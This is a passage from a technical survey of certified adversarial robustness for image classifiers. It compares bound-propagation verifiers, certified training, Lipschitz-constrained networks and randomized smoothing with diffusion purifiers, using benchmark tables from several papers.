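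These transformers classify an image by splitting it into patches and using attention to weight the patches against one another. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies an exponential function, so a verifier needs more complicated approximations than for a ReLU. The benchmark uses networks already simplified to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and with one type of layer replaced by another that is easier to bound. These networks classify only about 60% of clean images correctly, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

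Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which they could find an attack, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers in the main track, so the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are more reliable.

The rates in the table are a poor guide to the rates on ordinary test images. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, the designers removed the images that simple linear bounds could already certify, so the remaining queries are harder. But they also trained the CIFAR-100 networks with linear bounds, which makes those networks easier to verify than ordinary ones.

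### Networks trained to be certified

In an ordinary network, bounds often grow too fast to prove anything. If a unit has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input can vary by $\epsilon$ either way, the unit's interval extends $10\epsilon$ either way. A perturbation could move that one unit this far, but the same perturbation would usually affect the other units in the layer less. Interval propagation assumes that all the units can reach their extremes at once, and after five such layers the interval could be 100,000 times as wide as at the input.

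Certified training makes the network itself easier to bound. At each step of interval-based training, the program propagates the perturbation ball around a training image through the network and calculates the worst scores that the intervals allow. It then adjusts the weights to improve those scores. This favours small weights and fewer unstable units. But the intervals exaggerate the danger, so training on them alone costs a lot of accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes two losses:

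$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The first measures the error on images found by an attack, which underestimates the worst-case error. The second uses the interval bounds, which overestimate it. The designer sets $\kappa$ between 0 and 1.

Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way for a competition benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All radii are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

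| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

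At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network is more accurate on clean images than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. It may still be more robust, because if every timed-out image were safe, 74.61% of images would be safe with the wide network and 72.62% with the standard one. The wide network's 1,433 timeouts alone used almost 400 hours of computing if the queries ran one after another.

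At a radius of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 17.19% when Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it fooled any one of ten purifications. Kaulen's standard network gives the same answer every time, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker, and at least 35.49% of its test images are safe against any attack within that radius. The certified network is clearly more robust against an attacker with ten tries. But its clean accuracy is about 32 points lower than DiffPure's, and DiffPure's measured accuracy is higher when it takes a majority vote.

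Better training alone may not raise these figures much. Li and colleagues' 2022 ranking already included a network with a specialised architecture that had a certified accuracy of 40.06% at 8/255.

### How purifiers compare with the networks that tools can verify

One-pass purifiers are the easiest kind to encode, but the available evidence suggests that they are often not robust. The variational autoencoder that Nie and colleagues tested on the glasses task failed on every attacked photograph, so no verifier could have certified any of them. MagNet did no better when Meng and Chen attacked it with full knowledge of the purifier, although a certificate at a smaller radius might still be possible.

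Diffusion purifiers are more robust but much harder to encode. A standard diffusion network for CIFAR-10 typically contains attention layers and has about 36 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as the largest CIFAR-100 network in the competition. DiffPure runs its network many times on each image, and a verifier would have to analyse all those runs as one chain, even with the random numbers fixed. For ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, the purifier's input and output each have 196,608 values, more than the input of any image classifier in the table.

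If the defender verifies the purifier separately, putting a box around a purified CIFAR-10 image requires a lower and an upper bound for each of its 3,072 values. Verifying the purifier and a ten-label classifier as one network requires only nine final bounds, one for each margin. The verifier still has to bound the unstable units inside the purifier, because it uses those bounds to construct linear relaxations.

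None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe places a purifier in front of a classifier. Several join a generative model to a second network, so the tools can handle that combination. In those benchmarks, however, the allowed variation is defined through the generative model's latent inputs, and the attacker does not control every pixel.

Duong and colleagues verified something closer to the purifier's half of a split proof. They trained small variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10, based on a simplified version of the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each network they tried to prove 20 properties of the form

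$$\|P(x')-x\|_\infty\le\beta\quad\text{for every }x'\in B_\epsilon(x)$$

This means that every purified image stays within $\beta$ of the clean one. The table shows how many properties each method proved, given an hour and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The compositional method is Duong and colleagues' assume-guarantee approach, which uses the verifier NeuralSAT for the individual proofs.

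| Autoencoder | Parameters | Neurons | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | Compositional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10,000 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Wide | 39,000 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Deep | 15,000 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

These autoencoders are tiny for generative models, but even the base network has 43,000 neurons because a convolution uses the same few weights at every position. The weak results for α,β-CROWN are partly due to missing features. Duong and colleagues found that several of its optimisations did not support transposed convolutions, which decoders commonly use to enlarge an image.

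This experiment included no classifier, so its bounds alone do not guarantee any label. The box of images within $\beta$ of the clean one may also be larger than the original ball. The clean image is one of the possible inputs, so $\beta$ can't be smaller than the purifier's largest error on it. If the autoencoder changes a single colour value of a clean image by 13 brightness steps, $\beta$ must be at least 13/255, and the classifier would need a certificate at a larger radius than the attacker's 8/255. A useful proof would need a more specific description of the purifier's possible outputs, or bounds computed through both networks together.

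*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the current version of the standard language for verification queries, makes such a proof easier to write down, because a query can now refer to several networks and constrain values inside them. A defender could declare the purifier and classifier separately, require the purifier's output to equal the classifier's input, and set limits on the latent code. Every benchmark in the competition's main track already has a version in the new language.

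### Designing a purifier that can be verified

A designer who wants a certificate should start with a shallow purifier made of convolutions and ReLUs, because each extra layer can loosen the bounds and attention makes them harder to compute. The designer should also check that the verifier fully supports every type of layer, since a missing feature can prevent it from certifying an otherwise suitable design.

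How a network calculates its output also affects how hard it is to verify. The two versions of the clamp give the same output for every pixel value, but interval bounds prove only one of them safe without splitting. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable units, which can make proofs harder. Its 120 queries include both original and rewritten networks. The two leading tools settled all 120, with 96 proofs each, but SuperSimple, which does not split cases, proved only 28.

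For a purifier that subtracts its estimate of the noise from the input, linear bounds are a much better choice than intervals because they can track how the estimate depends on the input. A purifier that generates its output from a short latent code does not end with this subtraction, but it may lose more detail.

A short code is also a good place for the verifier to split the network into parts. When Duong and colleagues tested residual networks on CIFAR-10, both standard verifiers ran out of memory on networks with 12 or more blocks. Splitting a 110-layer network into parts let the researchers prove 13 of 20 properties. The bounds at the split have to be proved and tight. Without the step that tightens them, the compositional method proved only 3 of the 20 properties for the base autoencoder, the same number as NeuralSAT alone.

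The most important change is probably to training. The designer can apply certified training to the whole pipeline, which adjusts the purifier's weights to improve the margin bound at the classifier's output. Training only the purifier and keeping an existing classifier fixed would preserve one of the main attractions of purification, but an ordinary classifier's bounds can grow so fast that the purifier would have to shrink the perturbation almost to nothing. Training it to do so could also erase the details that distinguish one label from another, since a purifier that turned every image the same shade of grey would be very easy to bound.

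Retraining both networks avoids this, but the purifier may then not be worth including. It helps only if the verifier can prove that it narrows the range of images reaching the classifier. With the original clamp, the true range shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, but the interval bounds widen to 1.0, so a verifier relying on them would have tighter bounds without the purifier. The fairest test would compare the pipeline with a single classifier that has the same number of layers and the same certified training.

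## Lipschitz bounds on purifiers

A verifier has to start again for every image. A defender who knows the pipeline's Lipschitz constant can skip that work, because one number limits how fast the class scores can change anywhere. Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores that a classifier gives image $x$, with one entry per label. If $F$ has constant $L$, then

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

The gap is the lead of the top score over the runner-up. If the list of scores moves a distance $\Delta$, the attacker does best when the top score falls by $\Delta/\sqrt2$ and a rival rises by the same amount, which cuts the lead by $\sqrt2\,\Delta$. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

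$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

With a gap of 0.6 and $L=1$, the radius is 0.42. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, the divisor is 2 instead of $\sqrt2$. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of work on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that the certificate requires only one pass through the network.

A large gap between the top two class scores is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues give the example of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that has a gap of 10.2 on one image, which a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to close. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

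### Adding a purifier

Constants multiply along a pipeline. If the purifier has constant $L_P$ and the classifier $L_F$, then

$$\|F(P(x'))-F(P(x))\|_2\le L_F\,\|P(x')-P(x)\|_2\le L_F L_P\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule for any two functions with finite Lipschitz constants. A purifier with constant 3 cuts the radius in the example from 0.42 to 0.14 unless it also increases the classifier's lead. Restoring the radius to 0.42 would require a lead of 1.8 on the purified image. Because the classifier has constant 1, its lead can grow by the necessary 1.2 only if the purifier moves the clean image by at least 0.85.

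A good purifier tends to have a large Lipschitz constant because it maps inputs on either side of a class boundary to images that are far apart. Suppose an image is a single brightness value $h$, with clean images at 0 for class A and 1 for class B. The classifier's score is $0.5-h$, which is positive for A and negative for B. The factor $\sqrt2$ does not apply with a single score, so the certified radius at 0 is 0.5, the full distance to the boundary.

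Now we add a purifier that sends values below 0.4 to 0 and values above 0.6 to 1, and rises linearly in between. Its slope there is 5, so the certified radius falls to 0.1. The true safe distance is still 0.5, because the purified value crosses 0.5 exactly when the input does. A steeper purifier gives a smaller certified radius. Exact projection, as in the example with two lines in the plane, has no finite Lipschitz constant and so gets no certificate.

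If a designer requires a Lipschitz constant of 1, a purifier that keeps 0 and 1 in place must also leave every value between them unchanged. Similarly, under the $\ell_2$ norm, a purifier that returns two clean images unchanged must also return every blend of them unchanged. The purified version of the halfway blend, for example, can be no further from either image than the blend was, and only the blend itself satisfies both limits.

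Such a purifier can still remove changes that move an image outside the convex hull of the clean images. But the product rule gives no larger radius at a clean image, because the purifier leaves that image unchanged and the classifier's margin is therefore the same as without the purifier.

### Bounding the whole pipeline

The product of the two Lipschitz constants can overstate the pipeline's constant. Suppose a purifier triples differences in hair and leaves everything else unchanged, and the glasses classifier's output doesn't depend on hair. The product is 3, but the pipeline's true constant is 1. A direct bound on the pipeline would therefore keep the radius at 0.42.

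This doesn't remove the conflict at the class boundary. In the brightness example, the pipeline's score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 as the input goes from 0.4 to 0.6, so its Lipschitz constant is 5 however the defender calculates it. Dividing the classifier's scores by 5 would lower the constant to 1 but also shrink the lead to 0.1. Training could lower the constant without shrinking the lead, but only by making the purifier's step gentler. The best result here is the radius of 0.5 that the classifier had on its own.

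### Local constants

A local Lipschitz constant limits the stretching only within a given region, which avoids the conflict. The purifier outputs exactly 0 for every brightness within 0.4 of the clean image at 0, so its constant over that region is 0 and the label is safe up to a distance of 0.4. This certificate is four times as large as the global one for the same purifier.

The defender has to prove the local bound for every input in the ball, which brings back the verification problem that using a global constant avoids. Measuring the gradient at the clean image or at a sample of nearby points is not enough. The shrinking that Liu and Wei measured in diffusion purifiers suggests that local constants are small around many images, but an attacker could use a direction they did not sample.

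Attention layers are a further obstacle for diffusion purifiers. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite constant over all inputs, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. (There is a Lipschitz result for classifiers made directly from a diffusion model, but it does not cover a purifier placed in front of a separate classifier.)

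Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its input is bounded, and *OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024) derives an upper bound on it. The bound is very high for the sizes the paper uses on CIFAR-10, which are 64 image patches, 384 numbers per patch and 12 attention heads. Even with weight matrices of norm 1 and an input of total norm 10, it is about 580 for a single layer.

Gai and colleagues' own defence, OTAD, is meant to provide the benefit of local Lipschitz constants without a purifier. They observe that the ideal classifier cannot have a finite constant where two classes touch, so they control smoothness only near each input. They first train an ordinary network and store the features it computes for the training images. For a new image, OTAD finds the ten or so nearest training images and solves an optimisation problem to find a feature. Some function with a bounded Lipschitz constant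 must map the new image to this feature and the neighbours to theirs. A final layer then assigns the label.

The limit holds only while the set of neighbours stays the same, and a small change to the input can change that set. Gai and colleagues tested OTAD with attacks but gave no certified radii. On CIFAR-10, a version that used a small trained network to choose the neighbours had 86.1% accuracy under BPDA at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, but accuracy fell to 9.5% when the attack targeted that network. On MNIST, at a radius of 3, accuracy was 94.7% under BPDA but 41.6% under an attack that used only the system's outputs, so the BPDA figure overstated robustness.

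### Variational autoencoders with a guaranteed constant

For variational autoencoders, researchers have bounded how far an attack can move the reconstruction, the image that the decoder returns. The encoder adds random noise to the latent code, so the guarantee has to be probabilistic.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a model $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance $r$ of the original one. They showed that this holds for perturbations up to roughly

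$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest noise level in the code, $p$ is the probability of staying within $r$ without an attack, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. $\|J\|_F$ measures how much the average code changes with the input. More noise helps until it spoils the reconstruction. The formula treats the encoder as linear near the image and assumes that an attack leaves the noise level unchanged. A designer can evaluate it only after training.

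Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, removed these limitations by fixing the constants in advance. Let the decoder have constant $a$ and the encoder's average code constant $b$, and let $s$ be the length of the list of noise levels, which the designer fixes. Two reconstructions are within $r$ of each other if their codes are within $r/a$. The average squared distance between the codes of the clean and attacked images is at most $b^2\|x'-x\|_2^2+4s^2$. Markov's inequality turns this average into a limit on the chance of a large distance, so the reconstruction stays within $r$ with probability at least $\rho$ whenever

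$$\|x'-x\|_2<\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\rho)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2-4s^2}$$

With $r=8$, $\rho=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.22 when both constants equal 5, but only up to 0.05 when both equal 10.

To enforce the constants, Barrett and colleagues repeatedly corrected each layer's weight matrix with Björck orthonormalization until it preserved lengths. In the simplest case, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one correction and 0.995 after two. They replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups and never increases the distance between two inputs. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and multiplying each layer's output by 1.71 gives a three-layer network a constant of 5.

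The experiments used small, fully connected autoencoders on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. In every case, the guaranteed distance was smaller than the distance at which the attack succeeded, often by a wide margin. Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were the most useful. Smaller constants made the reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the models about as vulnerable as ordinary models.

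These results don't guarantee that an attacked image will be classified correctly. The tests included no classifier, and the bound compares the attacked reconstruction with the clean reconstruction, which might already show the wrong digit. A distance of 8 is enough to turn 64 pixels from black to white, and changing a 3 into an 8 probably takes fewer.

To guarantee the label, the defender needs $r$ to be at most the classifier's certified radius at the clean reconstruction. With a radius of 0.42 and both constants equal to 5, the noise alone is too large for the formula to guarantee anything. Decoding the average code removes the noise, but the purifier's constant can then be as high as $5\times5=25$. The pipeline's certified radius would then be $0.42/25\approx0.017$, or about four brightness steps on a single pixel.

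### Lipschitz-constrained classifiers in 2026

Classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have improved a great deal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Its network multiplies by matrices that preserve lengths, shifts some values to neighbouring positions in the image, and takes the absolute values of others. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The optimiser keeps the matrices length-preserving throughout training. The loss rewards a wide gap between the top two class scores, because with a narrow gap the certificates would be valid but cover only tiny perturbations.

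The table shows certified accuracy at three $\ell_2$ radii. Some of the networks also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Images | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
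| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

These radii are small. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.42 contains the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1.95/255, while covering the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. Kaulen's standard network had a higher certified accuracy, 66.04% at 2/255, but was about nine points less accurate on clean images than the largest LipNeXt network.

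On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues achieved a better result, 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but their certificates are probabilistic and take far more computation.

Brau and colleagues do not rank the ways of building such networks, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing time and on the target radius. They report that generated training images help consistently, though with diminishing returns. In the table, these images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 11.6 points. The pipeline does not use the diffusion model after training, so the model does not increase the pipeline's Lipschitz constant.

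Hu and colleagues did not test a purifier, so we cannot tell from their results whether one would help. Any benefit would have to outweigh the loss in certified radius under the product rule. For example, a purifier with Lipschitz constant 3 that left every gap unchanged would divide every certified radius by three. The largest CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 would then fall from 81.7% to 55.8%, its current certified accuracy at radius 0.42.

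## Certifying a randomly smoothed purifier

Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds both work through a network's layers, so neither is feasible for a large diffusion model. Randomized smoothing treats the whole pipeline as a black box. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs each copy through the purifier and the classifier, and takes the most common label. The certificate depends only on how one-sided that vote is.

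### The smoothing theorem

Let $h$ be any function that gives an image a label. Here it is the pipeline, $h(x)=f(P(x))$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $h$ is most likely to give a noisy copy:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_\eta\big[h(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each colour value. Suppose $h$ gives label A to a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then gives label A to every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

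$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. A true share above 0.9 gives a larger radius.

An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap heavily when $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much, look for the worst function that still gives label A to a share $p$ of the original cloud. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with label A on the side the attacker is moving away from. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. An attack of size $\epsilon$ brings the cloud's centre closer to the boundary by $\epsilon$,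 and the share of votes for A falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This stays above one half until $\epsilon$ reaches $R$. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 can cut the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and one of size 0.64 can cut it to 50%.

The argument doesn't depend on the function's layers, weights or gradients, and the function may even be random. It therefore applies to a diffusion purifier with attention layers, hundreds of denoising steps and its own random draws. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone, because the boundary could in fact be flat.

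The example of two lines in the plane shows how a flaw in a purifier affects the certified radius. With noise of 0.25 and a perfect generator, 97.7% of the noisy copies of a class A point end up on the lower line, which gives a radius of 0.5, the true safe distance. With the stray sliver at height 0.2, only about 78% of the noisy copies of the point beneath it end up on the lower line, and the radius falls to about 0.19. The defender doesn't have to find the sliver, because the lost votes already reduce the radius. The vote is also safer than a single projection, which an attacker could fool at that point with a move of just over 0.1.

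### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues guesses the winning label from 100 noisy copies. It then uses a fresh batch of 100,000 copies to compute a lower bound on that label's share, with a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If the lower bound is above one half, the defender puts it into the formula for $R$; otherwise the procedure abstains. The confidence level of the interval sets the 0.1% limit on false certificates.

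The number of copies also caps the radius, even for a function that gives every image the same label. If all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 copies and about $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000.

A deployed system needs far fewer noisy copies of an image to choose a label than to certify a radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, so that it returns a label different from the ideal vote's at most 0.1% of the time. It abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

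An attacker can exploit this. Just inside the certified radius, an attack may push the winning share down to barely over one half. The ideal vote still gives the right label, but a finite vote will usually abstain. A defender who wants a clear win has to settle for a smaller radius. In the example with noise 0.5 and a share of 0.9, the share is certain to stay above 60% only up to a distance of

$$0.5\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\Phi^{-1}(0.6)\big)\approx0.51$$

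### Diffusion denoised smoothing

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so its predictions vary from one noisy copy to the next and the theorem certifies almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by training the classifier on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced diffusion denoised smoothing, which puts an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier without training either.

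The smoothing theorem and the diffusion model describe noise differently. Smoothing produces $x+\sigma\eta$, where $\eta$ is now noise of standard deviation 1, while a diffusion model expects $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$. Multiplying the smoothed image by $\sqrt\alpha$ makes the two match if

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Since $\alpha$ falls steadily over diffusion time, each noise level corresponds to exactly one time. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0. The formula then gives $\alpha=0.5$, where signal and noise have equal weight.

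At that time step, the network predicts the noise $\hat\eta$ in the scaled image $x_t$. One subtraction gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\hat\eta}{\sqrt\alpha}$$

The classifier labels $\hat x$, and that label is one vote. The defender repeats this for every noisy copy.

DiffPure would continue with many small denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better after this one-shot version. Each step of the usual sampler adds fresh noise, which destroys some information about the original. With noise of 1.0, the full process produced sharp pictures that often showed something else, while the one-shot estimates were blurry but mostly faithful. The fresh noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to cause the problem. A sampler that adds none, with 35 network evaluations per image, raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy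 on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it would make every vote take about 35 times as much computation.

A denoiser trained only for the noise level in use did worse than a generative model. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate when the images were first denoised by a diffusion model trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate when the diffusion model was trained on the full range of noise.

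For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a transformer of 305 million parameters that is 88.6% accurate on its own. They used 1,000 test images and 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows certified accuracy by $\ell_2$ radius.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
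| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the radius is capped at 0.8 for noise of 0.25 and at 1.6 for noise of 0.5. Reports of this work usually give the best figure at each radius, which is 71.1% at 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49%, 37% and 19% at those radii.

No single system achieves all three of the newer figures. A defender has to choose a noise level before seeing the attack, and one who wants any protection at radius 2.0 gets 50.0% at radius 0.5, not 71.1%. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) object to the usual way of reporting for this reason.

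On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies per image, the best certified accuracy was 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these to 79.3%, 65.5% and 35.5%. That classifier had previously trained on a much larger set of photographs. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 did about as well after the same fine-tuning, with 63.8% at radius 0.5.

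### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies. It does not guarantee that purified images look like the originals, stay close together, or individually get the right label. The diffusion model matters only because better denoising makes the votes agree more often. If it turned a tenth of the copies of a cat into dogs, those copies would count as votes for the wrong class, and the certificate could still hold.

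DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise to an image and then denoises it, so one run is much like one vote, but the theorem does not certify DiffPure. With noise of 0.5 and 90% of votes correct on the clean image, the ideal vote is safe against an attack of size 0.5, but a single run could give the wrong label up to 39% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the risk on a single run below 0.1%, about 99.998% of votes on the clean image would have to be correct.

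The certificate also does not cover the pipeline without the added noise. If a defender certifies the vote but then purifies each input only once to save time, the certificate does not apply to the deployed system.

### Better purifiers and classifiers

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second, smaller round of noise. After purifying each noisy copy once, the system makes several slightly noisy versions of the result, classifies them all and averages the scores to get one vote. The classifier was trained on noisy images, so the extra noise makes purified images look more like its training data. Without this noise, putting a purifier in front of such a classifier gave worse results than using the classifier alone. The second noise level doesn't appear in the formula for the radius, because the theorem treats everything after the first noise as part of $h$.

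The next table compares three systems built on BEiT for ImageNet, at the best noise level for each radius.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images, no purifier | 82.0% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| DiffSmooth | 83.8% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |

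In the middle row, fine-tuning the same classifier on noisy images gave almost the same certified accuracy as a diffusion model at small radii, and better accuracy at large ones, without a purifier to run. Much of the jump from 49% to 71.1% at radius 0.5 therefore came from the stronger classifier. The diffusion model's advantage is that it provides a certificate without retraining, which matters when the defender can't change the classifier. DiffSmooth combines the two methods and does clearly better than either, although Zhang and colleagues tested it on only 500 images.

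Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, tried to fix the blur in one-shot denoising. Suppose the only clean images are the numbers −1 and 1, and a noisy copy, with noise of standard deviation 1.0, has the value 0.2. The one-shot estimate averages the two possible originals, weighted by how likely each is, and comes to about 0.2, which is neither image. A consistency model, which learns to jump straight to the end of a deterministic denoising path, returns 1 and needs only one network evaluation.

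With extra training to keep purified images perceptually close to the originals, this method certified 62.4% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 55.6% for one-shot diffusion. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it certified 21% at radius 0.25, compared with 15% for one-shot diffusion, but this test used only 100 images.

Certified accuracy can differ between papers even when the methods are similar, so a gain measured within one paper is better evidence than a gain over another paper's reported figure. Carlini and colleagues reported 63.0% at radius 0.5, but Li and colleagues got 55.6% from nearly the same one-shot pipeline. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) ran a diffusion model with BEiT on ImageNet at noise 0.5 and certified 51.6% at radius 0.5, while the original figure was 67.8%. Differences in image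 resolution, test images and sample counts may explain some of these gaps.

### Adapting the noise to the image

The formula for $R$ requires the same $\sigma$ for every input, even though some images withstand heavy noise and others don't. The proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, and if $\sigma$ depends on the input, an attacker can change the width as well as the position. Jeong and Shin report that later work found that several schemes with input-dependent $\sigma$ had no valid certificates.

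Multi-scale smoothing uses a short, fixed list of noise levels and starts with the highest. If one label wins more than half the votes, the system returns it. Otherwise it tries the next level down, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. The certificate has to rule out attacks that overturn the vote at the level where the system stopped, and attacks that create a false majority at a higher level that had none.

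Suppose no label has a majority at noise 1.0, and the most popular wrong label has 40% of the vote. At noise 0.25, the right label has 99%. The right label keeps its majority at noise 0.25 for perturbations up to $0.25\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=0.58$. The wrong label stays below one half at noise 1.0 for perturbations up to $1.0\,\Phi^{-1}(0.6)=0.25$. The certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.25.

Confident mistakes at high noise are therefore the main danger. A diffusion model may consistently fill in the wrong object when the background is familiar. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned theirs to produce varied outputs when it can't recover the original, so that the vote splits and the system moves down to a lower noise level. On ImageNet, a single noise level of 1.0 gave certified accuracies of 30.6% at radius 0, 25.8% at 0.5 and 12.6% at 2.0. Using three noise levels with the fine-tuned model raised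 these to 72.5%, 44.0% and 14.1%. Unlike the best-at-each-radius figures, these all come from one system that a defender could run.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) certified a purifier that adapts during denoising. The purifier starts from pure noise and pulls each step slightly towards the input, much as GDMP does. But it uses tools from differential privacy, the study of how much a noisy result reveals about its data, to keep the output's dependence on the input within a fixed budget.

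Each guided step mixes in a little of the input and then adds noise. Several looks at the input through noise of levels $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots$ reveal as much as one look at level $\sigma$, where

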